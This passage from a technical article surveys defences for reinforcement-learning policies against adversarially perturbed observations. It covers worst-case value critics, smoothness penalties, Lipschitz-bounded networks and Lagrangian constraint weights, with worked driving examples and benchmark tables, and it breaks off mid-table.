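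2. Find all the actions that the current policy could take if an adversary distorted the next observation.
3. Among these, find the action with the lowest value according to Q_low.
4. Move the estimate for the stored observation and action towards the reward plus the discounted lowest value.

Suppose the car earns a reward of 0.5 and the oncoming vehicle is then 30 m away. The critic gives braking at −5 a value of 14, full braking 13, accelerating at +1.6 a value of 11 and accelerating at +6 a value of 4, with values in between for other actions. The policy brakes at −5 on a clean observation, so an ordinary critic's target would be 0.5 + 0.99 × 14 = 14.4. An adversary with a budget of 0.03 can make the car accelerate at up to +1.6, which lowers the target to 11.4, and a budget of 0.05 lets it make the car accelerate at up to +6, which lowers the target to 4.5.

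No adversary has to drive the car for this. The distorted observation exists only inside the calculation, so old experience is enough.

Liang and colleagues prove that, if the policy stays fixed, repeatedly applying the update rule makes Q_low converge to the policy's true return under the strongest attack. If two estimates of Q_low differ by at most 10 everywhere, their lowest values over the same set of actions also differ by at most 10. After discounting with γ = 0.99, the updated estimates differ by at most 9.9. Each further update multiplies this bound by γ again, so it falls below 0.1 after about 460 updates. The estimates therefore converge to the same values from any starting point.

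Finding A(o) exactly is too hard when the policy is a neural network. WocaR-RL can instead use interval bound propagation, which passes a range of possible inputs through the network layer by layer and calculates a range of possible outputs. This range includes every reachable action but may also include others. For example, if two hidden units both hold the oncoming vehicle's distance and the network subtracts one from the other, the true result is always zero. Interval arithmetic allows one unit to be at its maximum while the other is at its minimum, so it gives a range around zero. Including extra actions can lower the minimum but never raise it, so the critic learns a value at or below the true worst-case return, which is why Liang and colleagues call it a lower bound.

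Two details weaken that guarantee for continuous actions. First, WocaR-RL looks for the worst action with 50 steps of gradient descent, which may miss the true minimum and so give a value that is too high. Second, Liang and colleagues' algorithm uses interval bounds to describe the set of actions, but their settings for the robot experiments list projected gradient descent, a search for damaging perturbations. A search finds only actions that an attack can produce and may miss some of them, so the minimum could again be too high. With a neural-network critic, Q_low is best treated as a pessimistic estimate rather than a certified limit.

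### From the estimate to a better policy

The policy is trained for both a high ordinary return and a high worst-attack return. In the PPO version, the update adds κ · Q_low(o, a) to PPO's usual measure of how much better than expected an action turned out. The weight κ starts at 0 and rises during training to 0.8 for Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, and to 0.5 for Ant. The perturbation budget also grows gradually.

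This update evaluates the action that the policy takes on the clean observation and assumes that attacks begin at the next step. It teaches the agent to avoid situations where later attacks would be dangerous, but it does little to keep an attack on the current observation from misleading the agent. WocaR-RL addresses that with a smoothness penalty, which has more weight in situations where the best and worst actions lead to very different returns. In Pong, the weight was high when the ball was close to the agent's paddle and low when the choice of action hardly mattered.

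The division of labour may explain the collapse that Nakanishi and colleagues saw when they adapted the method to SAC. Their EpsA method uses distorted observations in the policy's updates too, and its mixture of worst-case and random errors makes the critic less pessimistic. In most of their tasks, the weight on the worst case rose from 0 to 0.8 or 1 during training.

The same idea is simpler to apply when the adversary attacks the action rather than the observation. In *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025) let the adversary add up to ε directly to each action. The possible actions then form a small range around the intended one, which can be found without calculating through the policy network. They prove that exact updates never lower the policy's worst-case return, while Liang and colleagues prove only that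 their critic converges for a fixed policy. Improvement is harder to guarantee under observation attacks because changing the policy also changes which actions the adversary can produce.

Nie and colleagues also address conflicts between the ordinary critic and the worst-case critic, whose gradients can push the policy in opposing directions. When this happens, their method removes from each gradient the part that works against the other, then combines the two. They write their worst-case critic as Q_adv and train it to predict the agent's return, so high values are good, whereas Fan and colleagues use the same symbol for a critic that predicts collisions, so high values are bad.

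### Scores on robots and video games

Liang and colleagues compared WocaR-PPO with four other defences. SA-PPO adds only a smoothness penalty. ATLA-PPO uses the alternating training that Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2021. PA-ATLA-PPO does the same with a stronger adversary, PA-AD, which learns which way to push the action and then calculates a perturbation that pushes it that way. RADIAL-PPO trains on a loss built from bounds on the network's output.

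The table gives the average clean reward over 50 episodes, followed by the lowest average under random noise and four attacks. The budgets are 0.075 for Hopper, 0.05 for Walker2d and 0.15 for HalfCheetah and Ant.

| Method | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no defence | 3,167 → 160 | 4,472 → 804 | 7,117 → −660 | 5,687 → −2,580 |
| SA-PPO | 3,705 → 856 | 4,487 → 1,042 | 3,632 → 2,512 | 4,292 → −1,296 |
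| ATLA-PPO | 3,291 → 1,232 | 3,842 → 1,224 | 6,157 → 2,576 | 5,359 → 220 |
| PA-ATLA-PPO | 3,449 → 1,529 | 4,178 → 2,248 | 6,289 → 3,840 | 5,469 → 2,986 |
| RADIAL-PPO | 3,740 → 1,439 | 5,251 → 1,395 | 4,724 → 2,674 | 5,076 → 1,544 |
| WocaR-PPO | 3,616 → 2,390 | 4,156 → 2,722 | 6,032 → 4,269 | 5,596 → 3,164 |

WocaR-PPO had the best worst-case score on all four robots. Its lead over PA-ATLA-PPO was large on Hopper but only 178 points on Ant, where PA-ATLA-PPO's reward typically varied by 364 points between episodes. Compared with undefended PPO, WocaR-PPO's clean reward was 15% lower on HalfCheetah, 7% lower on Walker2d, 2% lower on Ant and 14% higher on Hopper. On Walker2d, RADIAL-PPO scored over 1,000 points higher than WocaR-PPO on clean observations but much lower under attack.

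The attacks were demanding, since the researchers trained 100 adversaries for each type of learned attack and reported the most damaging. They picked each method's policy for its middling performance among 30 trained agents, so the scores do not come from lucky runs. The comparison with undefended PPO is less certain, because its scores on clean observations and under three of the attacks exactly match those that Zhang and colleagues published in 2021. Memory of earlier observations can by itself make a policy more robust. WocaR-PPO's policies have such a memory, but descriptions of the undefended network conflict on whether it had one too.

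In Walker2d, the PA-ATLA-PPO robot learned to hop on one leg, which Liang and colleagues suggest may be a sign of overfitting to its adversary. The WocaR-PPO robot lowered its body, a more general way to avoid falling.

For video games with a fixed set of actions, WocaR-RL extends deep Q-learning (DQN), which trains a critic and always takes the action with the highest value. The next table shows the clean score and the score under the PA-AD attack, which could change each pixel's brightness by up to 3 levels out of 255.

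| Game | DQN, no defence | SA-DQN | RADIAL-DQN | WocaR-DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 → −19.0 | 21.0 → 18.7 | 21.0 → 13.2 | 21.0 → 19.7 |
| Freeway | 34.0 → 4.7 | 30.0 → 9.5 | 33.1 → 10.8 | 31.2 → 12.3 |
| BankHeist | 1,308 → 102 | 1,245 → 489 | 1,178 → 508 | 1,220 → 754 |
| RoadRunner | 45,527 → 203 | 44,638 → 5,516 | 44,675 → 1,290 | 44,156 → 8,239 |

WocaR-DQN again did best under attack, but in RoadRunner it kept less than a fifth of its clean score. The published formula gives the ordinary value a weight of κ and the worst-attack value a weight of 1 − κ. The training schedule sets κ to 0 for the first 2 million steps, so training would start with the worst case alone, but the text describes the opposite. Anyone implementing this version should therefore compare the formula with the code.

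### Training cost and ablations

Training without an adversary saved simulator steps. Liang and colleagues trained the robot policies on the same type of graphics card and give these figures:

| Robot and cost | WocaR-PPO | SA-PPO | RADIAL-PPO | PA-ATLA-PPO | ATLA-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, hours | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 5.2 | 5.6 |
| Hopper, million steps | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
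| Ant, hours | 8.7 | 8.9 | 10.2 | 12.3 | 12.8 |
| Ant, million steps | 7.5 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

Ant took 4 hours according to the accompanying text but 8.7 hours according to the table. The search for the worst action took 18% of the training time. On the video games, WocaR-DQN trained in about 18 hours, compared with 17 for RADIAL-DQN and 35 for SA-DQN.

When every method was limited to the number of training steps WocaR-PPO used, the alternating methods fell further behind. On Ant, PA-ATLA-PPO's worst score dropped from 2,986 to 1,765, so WocaR-PPO's lead grew from 178 points to about 1,400. WocaR-PPO's advantage on Ant is therefore small for a designer with a fast simulator, but it matters much more when training steps are limited.

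Ablations that removed one part of the method at a time suggest that every part helps. Without the smoothness penalty, WocaR-PPO became less robust, but it still did better than the alternating methods did without theirs. Liang and colleagues conclude that the worst-attack critic contributes most. Removing the importance weight also reduced robustness, and adding that weight to SA-PPO improved SA-PPO's robustness.

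The weight κ sets the trade-off between clean reward and reward under attack. The researchers trained policies with 40 values of κ between 0 and 1 on three of the robots. Higher values raised the reward under attack and lowered the clean reward. When κ was close to 0, the policies resembled ordinarily trained ones, with a high clean reward and a very low reward under attack.

During training, the critic's estimates rose and fell with the rewards that the policies earned under the strongest attacks, so the critic can show whether a policy is becoming more robust. But the estimates and rewards were on different scales, because PPO normalises rewards to keep learning stable. On Walker2d, the estimates lay roughly between −4 and 2, while the rewards ran into the thousands. A designer who wants the robot to keep at least 2,000 points under attack therefore cannot use that number as a threshold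 on Q_low. They would first have to convert it to the critic's scale and then check the result against real attacks.

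## Penalising changes of action between clean and perturbed observations

A smoothness penalty adds a term to the policy's training loss that penalises every change of action between a clean observation and a perturbed one, whether or not the change is harmful. Unlike a value bound, it needs no critic.

The designer first chooses a distance D between two outputs. Each update of the policy then has three steps:

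1. Take a batch of clean observations from the collected experience.
2. For each observation o, search within the budget ε for the perturbed observation o′ that makes the distance largest.
3. Average these distances, multiply the average by a weight κ, and add it to the policy's loss.

The policy therefore minimises

L(φ) + κ · E[ max D( π(·|o), π(·|o′) ) ], with the maximum over all o′ within the budget

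where L is the ordinary loss, such as the negative of the critic's estimate in DDPG, and κ is a weight that the designer has to tune.

In the driving example, the acceleration is 220x − 71. If the slope is k instead of 220, an error of 0.05 in x changes the acceleration by 0.05k, so the squared difference is 0.0025k², or 121 at k = 220. A smaller slope lowers the penalty, so training makes the car react less to the measured distance. The constant −71 cancels out of the difference, so the penalty does not indicate whether the car should wait or go when the distance is uncertain. The rest of the loss has to determine that.

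The perturbed observations are used only during the update, so the policy can collect experience without any attack. A designer can also combine the penalty with adversarial training, as Nakanishi and colleagues did in VALT.

A different kind of smoothness penalty compares actions at successive time steps, to prevent jerky movement. *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the property this encourages temporal smoothness, and calls low sensitivity to small input changes in any direction spatial smoothness. Temporal smoothness prevents jerky actions when there is no sensor noise, but noisy observations require spatial smoothness too. An attacker can shift the readings in directions that ordinary driving never produces, and penalising differences between successive actions does not reduce the policy's sensitivity in those directions.

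### Measuring the distance

For a deterministic policy, the simplest penalty is the squared difference between the two actions, ‖π(o) − π(o′)‖². Its size depends on the units of the actions, so a designer who rescales the actions also has to change the penalty's weight.

When a policy outputs action probabilities, the penalty needs a measure of the difference between two distributions, P and Q. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(P(a)/Q(a)) over actions drawn from P. Total-variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same set of actions, and lies between 0 and 1. Jensen–Shannon divergence is the average of the KL divergences from P and from Q to an equal mixture of the two.

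Many policies for continuous actions draw the action from a Gaussian distribution, a bell curve with mean μ and spread σ. If the two Gaussians have the same spread, the KL divergence is

(μ − μ′)² / (2σ²)

With σ = 0.5 and means 0.1 apart, this gives 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02. The table compares the distances for this pair, for two Gaussians with means 11 apart (like the car's −5 and +6 m/s²), and for a two-action policy that brakes with 90% probability on the clean observation and 80% on the perturbed one.

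| Distance | Gaussians 0.1 apart | Gaussians 11 apart | 90% against 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared difference of means | 0.01 | 121 | not defined |
| Kullback–Leibler | 0.02 | 242 | 0.037 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.005 | 0.69 | 0.010 |
| Total variation | 0.08 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

KL divergence is easy to compute for Gaussians and keeps growing as the means move apart, so it gives a useful gradient even for very different actions. But it depends on the order of the two distributions (swapping the 90% and 80% gives 0.044), and it is infinite if an action has zero probability under Q but not under P. Jensen–Shannon divergence is symmetric and never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, but it has no simple formula for Gaussians. It also levels off near that maximum, so its gradient practically vanishes for actions as different as −5 and +6 m/s². Total variation levels off in the same way.

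Because the KL penalty divides by σ², a policy that also learns its own spread can lower the penalty by acting more randomly. For example, doubling σ from 0.5 to 1 cuts the divergence from 0.02 to 0.005 with the means unchanged.

For deterministic policies, total variation is 1 whenever the two actions differ. Zhang and colleagues (2020) therefore imagine adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each action. For small differences, the total variation is then proportional to ‖π(o) − π(o′)‖/σ, so they penalise the unsquared difference. Their formula gives 0.16 for the first pair in the table, twice the true total variation, because it omits a factor of ½. Tuning the penalty's weight compensates for this, but anyone using the distance in their theorem has to halve it.

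DQN, which always takes the action with the highest value, has the same problem in another form. The distance is 0 if the top action stays the same and 1 if it changes, so there is no gradient to follow. Zhang and colleagues instead penalise the margin between the original top action a* and its best competitor:

max( Q(o′, a) − Q(o′, a*), −c ), at the worst o′ and the best other action a

Suppose waiting is the highest-valued action on the clean observation, but under the worst perturbation waiting has a value of 12 and going has a value of 12.5. The penalty is then 0.5. It falls as the value of waiting rises relative to that of going, and stops changing once waiting's value is higher by the small constant c.

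### The loss of value under attack

Zhang and colleagues proved a theorem that connects such distances to the return. Let V(o) be the policy's expected return from o without attacks, and V_attack(o) its return under the strongest adversary within the budget. Then for every o

V(o) − V_attack(o) ≤ α · max D_TV( π(·|o), π(·|o′) )

α = 2 R_max · [ 1 + γ/(1 − γ)² ]

D_TV is total variation, R_max is the largest absolute reward in one step, and the maximum covers every observation and every perturbation of it within the budget.

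The proof treats a policy and a fixed adversary together as a second policy, which chooses on o the action that the first would choose on o′. The return lost under attack is therefore the difference in return between two policies in the same environment. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) had already proved a bound on this difference, with two parts. The first covers immediate rewards, whose expected value at a step differs by at most 2 R_max D if the two policies are a distance D apart. The second covers the effect of different actions leading to different situations later, and is at most 2γ R_max D/(1 − γ)². The square arises because the actions can differ at each of the roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps that matter, and each difference can affect the rewards of about as many steps after it.

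With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, α = 2 × (1 + 9,900) = 19,802. This is slightly too low. In the theorem of Achiam and colleagues the first part is divided by 1 − γ, and the later proof leaves that division out. Restoring it gives

2 R_max/(1 − γ) + 2γ R_max/(1 − γ)² = 2 R_max/(1 − γ)²

which is 20,000.

Both constants are very large. All returns in this setting lie between −100 and 100, so no attack can reduce the return by more than 200. The theorem improves on that trivial limit only if the total-variation distance is below about 0.01, or in general below 1 − γ. For Gaussian policies with σ = 0.5, the means would have to stay within 0.0125 m/s² of each other. At a budget of 0.05, this allows a slope of at most 0.25. The car would then practically ignore the traffic, since its acceleration would change by at most 0.25 m/s² as the oncoming vehicle approached from 100 m to the crossing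 point.

A better proof could not shrink the constant much, because the loss in some tasks comes close to the bound. Suppose a policy earns 1 at every step as long as it acts correctly, but a single wrong action makes the reward −1 at that step and every later one. If attacks raise the probability of the wrong action from 0 to 0.1% per step, the expected return falls from 100 to about 82, a loss of about 18 compared with a bound of 20.

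The theorem justifies the direction of the method, because reducing the largest distance lowers the bound on how much value an attack can remove. It doesn't guarantee that a trained policy will perform usefully. Training averages the distance over sampled observations, while the theorem needs the maximum over all observations. For PPO, the penalty uses KL divergence, which is a legitimate substitute because total variation never exceeds the square root of half the KL divergence, but it loosens the bound further. For a deterministic policy, the theorem requires noise on the actions when the policy is in use, because without it the distance is 1 whenever the action changes.

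The bound also limits only how much return a policy loses under attack, not how low its clean return can be. Zhang and colleagues give an example with three situations, in which an adversary can make any situation look like any other. The best clean policy earns 100 without attacks and 0 under attack. A policy that picks between the two actions at random in every situation earns 50 in both cases, so it loses nothing under attack even though its clean return is only half that of the best clean policy.

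### Searching for the worst perturbation

How well the penalty works depends on the search for the perturbed observation o′. When o′ equals the clean observation o, the distance between the two actions is at its minimum of zero and its gradient is also zero, so a gradient search that starts there never moves.

Random noise avoids this problem with the least computation. The training code draws a random error within the budget and compares the policy's outputs with and without it, which takes one extra pass through the network. With many measurements, though, random errors mostly cancel out. If an action depends equally on all 111 of Ant's measurements, the worst perturbation shifts them all in the harmful direction, and a typical random error within the same budget changes the action only about one eighteenth as much. A policy can therefore look smooth under random noise and still be very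 sensitive in a few directions.

Projected gradient ascent starts from a random perturbation, moves it repeatedly in the direction that increases the distance, and clips it back into the budget after each step. Every step needs a forward and a backward pass. The search can stop at a local maximum, so it may underestimate the maximum distance. Training then penalises sensitivity only to the perturbations that the search finds, and the policy may stay sensitive to others.

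Langevin sampling adds fresh random noise at each gradient step:

o′ ← clip( o′ + η · ∇D + √(2η/β) · ξ )

where η is the step size, ξ is standard Gaussian noise, and β is an inverse temperature, so a higher β means less noise. The noise lets the search start at the clean observation and leave shallow local maxima. Zhang and colleagues used 10 steps for PPO and 5 for DDPG. Training took far less than ten times as long, since the simulator uses most of the time in many tasks. The result can still be too low. Anyone copying the method should check two details: the published update subtracts the gradient, which would shrink the distance, and the stated β of 0.00001 makes sense only as a temperature. As an inverse temperature it would produce noise hundreds of times larger than the budget.

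Convex relaxation calculates an upper limit on the change in the network's output instead of searching for the largest change. It replaces each unit's nonlinear response with straight lines above and below it, then works out the largest change these lines permit. A small limit guarantees that the true change is small, which none of the searches can do. However, a loose limit penalises changes that no attack could cause. Interval bound propagation, the fastest relaxation, takes about two extra forward passes, but its loose limits can make training unstable. Zhang and colleagues combined it with a tighter method that takes a few times as long as a forward pass. On video games, plain DQN trained in about 15 hours, the version with a gradient search in 40, and the version with convex relaxation in 50.

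In all these experiments the budget started at zero and grew during training.

### Results for PPO, DDPG and DQN

Adding the penalty to the three standard methods gives SA-PPO, SA-DDPG and SA-DQN, where SA stands for "state-adversarial". Zhang and colleagues tested the PPO and DDPG policies with five attacks: random noise, maximal action difference, a critic-based attack, Robust Sarsa, and a mixture of Robust Sarsa and maximal action difference. Robust Sarsa trains a new critic for the frozen policy and searches for the perturbation that leads to the action with the lowest estimated value. This critic is also trained with a smoothness penalty, so that small errors in its estimates don't misdirect the attack.

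The table gives the average clean reward over 50 episodes, followed by the lowest average under any of the five attacks.

| Method | Hopper (ε = 0.075) | Walker2d (0.05) | Humanoid (0.075) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no defence | 3,168 → 733 | 4,620 → 914 | 5,271 → 884 |
| PPO, attacked in 50% of steps | 174 → 42 | −11 → −12 | 234 → 98 |
| SA-PPO, Langevin | 3,523 → 1,403 | 4,912 → 2,468 | 6,624 → 6,074 |
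| SA-PPO, convex relaxation | 3,704 → 1,224 | 4,487 → 2,076 | 6,401 → 4,690 |

The penalty roughly doubled the reward under attack on two robots and raised it almost sevenfold on Humanoid, with little or no loss of clean reward. On Humanoid, which has 376 measurements, it also improved clean performance. The researchers had already retuned plain PPO on Humanoid, raising its reward from about 2,000 to about 5,000, so poor tuning doesn't explain the improvement. They trained each version at least 15 times, and the typical SA-PPO policy was again more robust than the typical PPO policy.

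The collapse of ordinary adversarial training is less informative. PPO has no critic for individual actions, so its training adversary searched for the perturbed observation with the lowest V(o′), which need not lead the policy to a bad action in the true state. The alternating methods compared earlier used better adversaries and did not collapse. SA-PPO's lead over undefended PPO is solid against these five attacks, though the learned adversaries that Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2021 can lower its scores further.

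Measured robustness depends considerably on the attack. The undefended Walker2d policy's score fell only from 4,620 to 4,469 under the maximal action difference attack, but to 914 under Robust Sarsa. On Hopper, the SA-PPO policy trained with Langevin sampling scored 2,997 under the first attack and 1,403 under the second. A smoothness penalty penalises the same quantity that the maximal action difference attack maximises, so that attack alone is a poor test of the penalty.

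For DDPG the researchers trained 11 policies for each setting and reported the one with the median attacked reward:

| Task (ε) | DDPG, no defence | DDPG, attacked in 50% of steps | SA-DDPG, Langevin | SA-DDPG, convex relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (0.2) | 1,487 → 142 | 1,522 → 31 | 2,186 → 2,007 | 2,254 → 1,820 |
| Hopper (0.075) | 3,302 → 606 | 2,694 → 41 | 3,068 → 1,609 | 3,128 → 1,202 |
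| Inverted pendulum (0.3) | 1,000 → 92 | 1,000 → 39 | 1,000 → 423 | 1,000 → 1,000 |
| Reacher (1.5) | −4.4 → −27.9 | −5.2 → −25.8 | −5.4 → −12.1 | −5.2 → −12.4 |
| Walker2d (0.05) | 1,870 → 790 | 1,818 → 837 | 3,318 → 1,210 | 4,540 → 1,986 |

The clean rewards for training with attacks in 50% of steps come from the paper's full results, because its summary table mistakenly repeats those of undefended DDPG. SA-DDPG was more robust on every task. Langevin sampling was the better search on Ant and Hopper, but only convex relaxation kept the pendulum upright under every attack. On Walker2d, the reward under attack averaged 1,986 but varied by about 2,000 between episodes, so the policy often fell early.

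The attack on the video games could change each pixel's brightness by at most one level out of 255. The last row gives the share of actions proved, using convex relaxation, to stay the same under any attack within this limit.

| Method | Pong | Freeway | BankHeist | RoadRunner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, no defence | 21 → −21 | 34 → 0 | 1,308 → 56 | 45,534 → 0 |
| DQN, attacked in 50% of frames | 10 → −21 | 25 → 0 | 1,126 → 9 | 22,944 → 14 |
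| SA-DQN, gradient search | 21 → 21 | 34 → 24 | 1,245 → 1,006 | 34,032 → 20,402 |
| SA-DQN, convex relaxation | 21 → 21 | 30 → 30 | 1,235 → 1,232 | 44,638 → 44,678 |
| Certified actions, convex relaxation | 100% | 100% | 98% | 48% |

With convex relaxation, the attacks had almost no effect, but the Freeway score on clean observations fell from 34 to 30. The protection also depends on the perturbation budget. SA-DQN lost most of its RoadRunner score under the larger perturbations that Liang and colleagues allowed.

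In Pong, the certificate covers every action in the tested games, so no attack within the budget could have changed their scores. Once some actions lack a certificate, such a proof quickly becomes impractical, because an adversary that can choose between two actions at just 20 steps creates about a million possible games to check.

For continuous actions, a certificate can only limit how far the action moves. On Ant, whose eight actions each run from −1 to 1, the certified limit on the change fell from 3.97 for plain DDPG to 0.18 for SA-DDPG. On Hopper, the certified KL divergence averaged 32 for plain PPO and 0.12 for SA-PPO. A KL divergence of 0.12 allows a total-variation distance of up to 0.25, which is 25 times the largest distance at which the theorem improves on the trivial limit. The theorem therefore cannot explain why the policies are clearly more robust in the tests.

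### Smoothness as an aid to learning

Smooth regularized reinforcement learning (SR2L), introduced by Shen, Li and colleagues (2020) in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Robust and Smooth Policy*, uses nearly the same penalty for a different reason. In many physical tasks, similar situations call for similar actions. Training a network that can represent wildly varying policies therefore means searching a much larger space than necessary, and a smoothness penalty narrows the search.

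They built three versions. The first adds the penalty to trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a forerunner of PPO that limits the KL divergence between successive policies. Its distance is the average of the KL divergences in both directions, known as Jeffreys divergence. (One line of the published algorithm labels it with the abbreviation for Jensen–Shannon, so an implementer should follow the written definition.) The second version adds the squared difference of actions to DDPG's policy update. The third leaves DDPG's policy alone and penalises its critic for changes in value between nearby observations:

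( Q(o, a) − Q(o′, a) )²

Since the policy follows the critic, a smoother critic should lead to a smoother policy. All three versions find o′ with 10 steps of projected gradient ascent, using a step size of one fifth of the perturbation budget.

The experiments used simulated robots, with 10 training runs of 500,000 steps for each method and task. TRPO with the penalty reached a higher average reward than plain TRPO on all four robots tested, and its runs varied less. On Swimmer and HalfCheetah, the penalty mainly improved the worst runs. The two DDPG versions showed a similar pattern. Shen and colleagues published these results only as graphs. They tuned the budget and the penalty weight by grid search and kept every other setting at its default, so some of the gain may come from the extra tuning.

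They also disturbed the observations of trained policies on Swimmer and HalfCheetah, and the reward fell more slowly with the penalty than without. But they used only random noise and perturbations chosen to change the action most. Zhang and colleagues found that an attack that maximises the change in action missed most of the weakness of an undefended walker. The SR2L results are therefore better evidence for faster and more reliable learning than for robustness against a determined attacker.

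### Limiting sensitivity by construction

A designer can also build a network that cannot react strongly to small changes. A policy has a Lipschitz constant of at most C if

‖π(o) − π(o′)‖ ≤ C · ‖o − o′‖ for every pair of observations

The steep driving policy has a Lipschitz constant of 220. A Lipschitz-bounded network keeps this constant below a chosen limit whatever weights it learns. It needs no search for perturbations and no penalty weight, and the limit also holds on observations that did not occur in training.

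Spectral normalization scales each layer's weights so that the layer cannot stretch the difference between two inputs by more than a set factor. The product of these factors limits the stretch of the whole network, but it is often far higher than the network's true maximum stretch, its Lipschitz constant. Suppose the first layer doubles one measurement and halves another, and the second layer does the reverse. Each layer can stretch a difference by a factor of 2, so the calculated limit is 4, but the two layers together change nothing and the true constant is 1. Enforcing a limit this way therefore restricts the network more than necessary. *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks* (2024) points out that spectral normalization was the only such method researchers had tried in deep reinforcement learning, and compares it with newer designs on swinging up a pendulum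 and playing Pong.

The usual perturbation budget limits the change in each coordinate, while a Lipschitz constant usually refers to Euclidean distance. An adversary that shifts all 111 of Ant's measurements by ε moves the observation a Euclidean distance of about 10.5ε, so the limit on the constant has to be about ten times stricter than if that distance were ε.

A Lipschitz limit applies equally at every observation. A penalty on the average change in action lets a policy change its action sharply at a few observations if the gain in return outweighs the penalty. This allows rare, dangerous jumps, but also jumps that the task requires.

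### When the action has to change sharply

At a junction, a car should either wait or go. Suppose it is travelling at 8 m/s, 20 m short of the crossing point, and the oncoming vehicle is 37.5 m away from that point at 15 m/s. If the car brakes at 5 m/s², it stops after about 6 m. If it accelerates at 6 m/s², it reaches the crossing point in about 1.6 seconds, well ahead of the other vehicle. If it holds its speed, both vehicles reach the crossing point after 2.5 seconds.

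Compromising between the two safe actions therefore causes a crash. A policy whose acceleration varies continuously must pass through the intermediate values somewhere, but the steeper its slope, the less often it does so. With a slope of 220, its acceleration is between −2 and +2 over a range of only 1.8 m. If a smoothness penalty reduces the slope to 22, that range grows to 18 m, and the policy chooses an intermediate acceleration in many more situations.

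*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Regularization* (2023) gives a condition under which this problem doesn't arise. If the rewards and the environment's transitions change smoothly with the state, some smooth policy achieves a return within any chosen margin of the best. A smaller margin may require a more sensitive policy, and halving the margin doubles the sensitivity that the theorem allows. A collision penalty violates the condition because the reward drops by a full point between a near miss and a touch. Shen and colleagues likewise recommend their penalty for environments where a small change of state doesn't drastically change the best action.

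The smooth policy in that proof chooses each action with a probability that rises gradually with the action's value. A car could similarly shift from mostly waiting to mostly going without ever choosing the dangerous accelerations in between, but its policy would need a distribution with two peaks. The usual Gaussian policy has only one, and its mean passes through those accelerations as it moves from −5 to +6.

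Walking robots have no obvious choice of this kind, but enforcing smoothness can lower their reward too. In Liang and colleagues' comparison, SA-PPO earned only about half of undefended PPO's clean reward on HalfCheetah.

A car with unreliable sensors can still make sharp decisions safely. Suppose going is safe whenever the oncoming vehicle is at least 32 m away, waiting is always safe, and readings can be wrong by up to 5 m. A car that goes only if the reading is at least 37 m is then safe under every possible error, even though its action jumps from −5 to +6 at that threshold. When the vehicle is really 35 m away, an adversary can switch the car between waiting and going, but both choices are safe. A smoothness penalty would still include the full squared difference of 121 there and push the policy towards hesitation, whereas a bound on the change in value would allow the jump as long as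 waiting causes little delay.

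## Setting the strength of the constraints

Value bounds and smoothness penalties both give up some return for safer or steadier behaviour, so a designer must choose how strongly to apply them. The designer can either fix a penalty weight or set a threshold and let a Lagrange multiplier determine the weight.

### A fixed weight or a threshold

Let J(π) be the policy's return and C(π) the average of the quantity to limit, such as the predicted collisions or the squared difference between clean and perturbed actions. With a fixed weight κ, training maximises

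J(π) − κ · C(π)

With a threshold d, the designer wants the highest return among the policies with C(π) ≤ d. The Lagrangian puts both into one expression:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ · ( C(π) − d ), with λ ≥ 0

If a policy exceeds the threshold, raising λ lowers L without limit. If it meets the threshold, L is lowest at λ = 0, where it equals the return. The policy whose lowest L is highest is therefore the best one that meets the threshold. To look for it, training alternates between two updates:

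1. Hold λ fixed and change the policy to raise L. Since λd does not depend on the policy, this is the same update as with a fixed weight κ = λ.
2. Hold the policy fixed and change λ to lower L. The slope of L with respect to λ is −(C − d), so a downhill step of size η gives

λ ← max( 0, λ + η · (C − d) )

λ is the most return the car will give up per predicted collision avoided, as the four accelerations in the section on value bounds illustrate. Switching from +1 to −2 m/s² lowers the predicted collisions by 0.022 and the return by 0.4, which gives up about 18 points of return per collision avoided. The car therefore makes this switch only if λ is above 18. If λ is below 6, it keeps accelerating at +6 m/s², and if λ is above 100, it brakes at −5 m/s².

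A fixed weight is a single number, but it has no direct physical meaning. If all rewards double, the weight has to double too, and only trial runs show how large C will be for a given weight. A threshold is easier to interpret, and λ adapts to the scale of the rewards, but the designer has to choose the step η, the starting value of λ, how often to update it, and usually a maximum. *Robust Lagrangian and Adversarial Policy Gradient for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Bossens, 2023) started λ at 1 or 50, depending on the task, and capped it at 500. The step for λ was ten times smaller than the step for the policy, and both shrank during training.

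### Why violations remain

λ responds only to violations that have already happened, so a policy can break the constraint for much of its training. The update rule does limit the average violation. Each update raises λ by at least η(C − d), so after T updates

average of (C − d) ≤ (final λ − starting λ) / (ηT)

If λ stays bounded, the average excess shrinks towards zero as training gets longer, although C can still far exceed the threshold at individual updates. A fixed weight does not provide even this limit on the average, because training never compares C with a threshold.

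Both methods also limit only an average, so rare failures can remain. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) prove in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* that if breaking the constraint would earn more return, the best permitted policy reaches the threshold exactly. Suppose a careful policy averages 0.002 collisions per episode and earns 14.0, while a fast one averages 0.08 and earns 15.3. A car that picks the fast policy at random in 10% of episodes averages about 0.01 collisions and earns 14.13. With a threshold of 0.01, training favours this mixture over the careful policy. A designer should therefore treat the threshold as the amount of harm to expect, and set it lower if a safety margin is needed.

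### A worked example with published settings

Fan and colleagues use a multiplier step of 5×10⁻⁵ with their threshold of 0.01, and train for at most 90,000 environment steps. The paper doesn't specify the initial value of λ or how often it is updated. If λ starts at 0 and is updated once per environment step, and C stays at 0.11, the excess over the threshold is 0.1 and each update adds 5×10⁻⁶, so λ reaches only 0.45 after 90,000 updates.

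The next table applies this steady excess to the value bound, with the same four accelerations as before.

| Multiplier step η | λ after 90,000 updates | Updates until λ passes 18 | Car's choice at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
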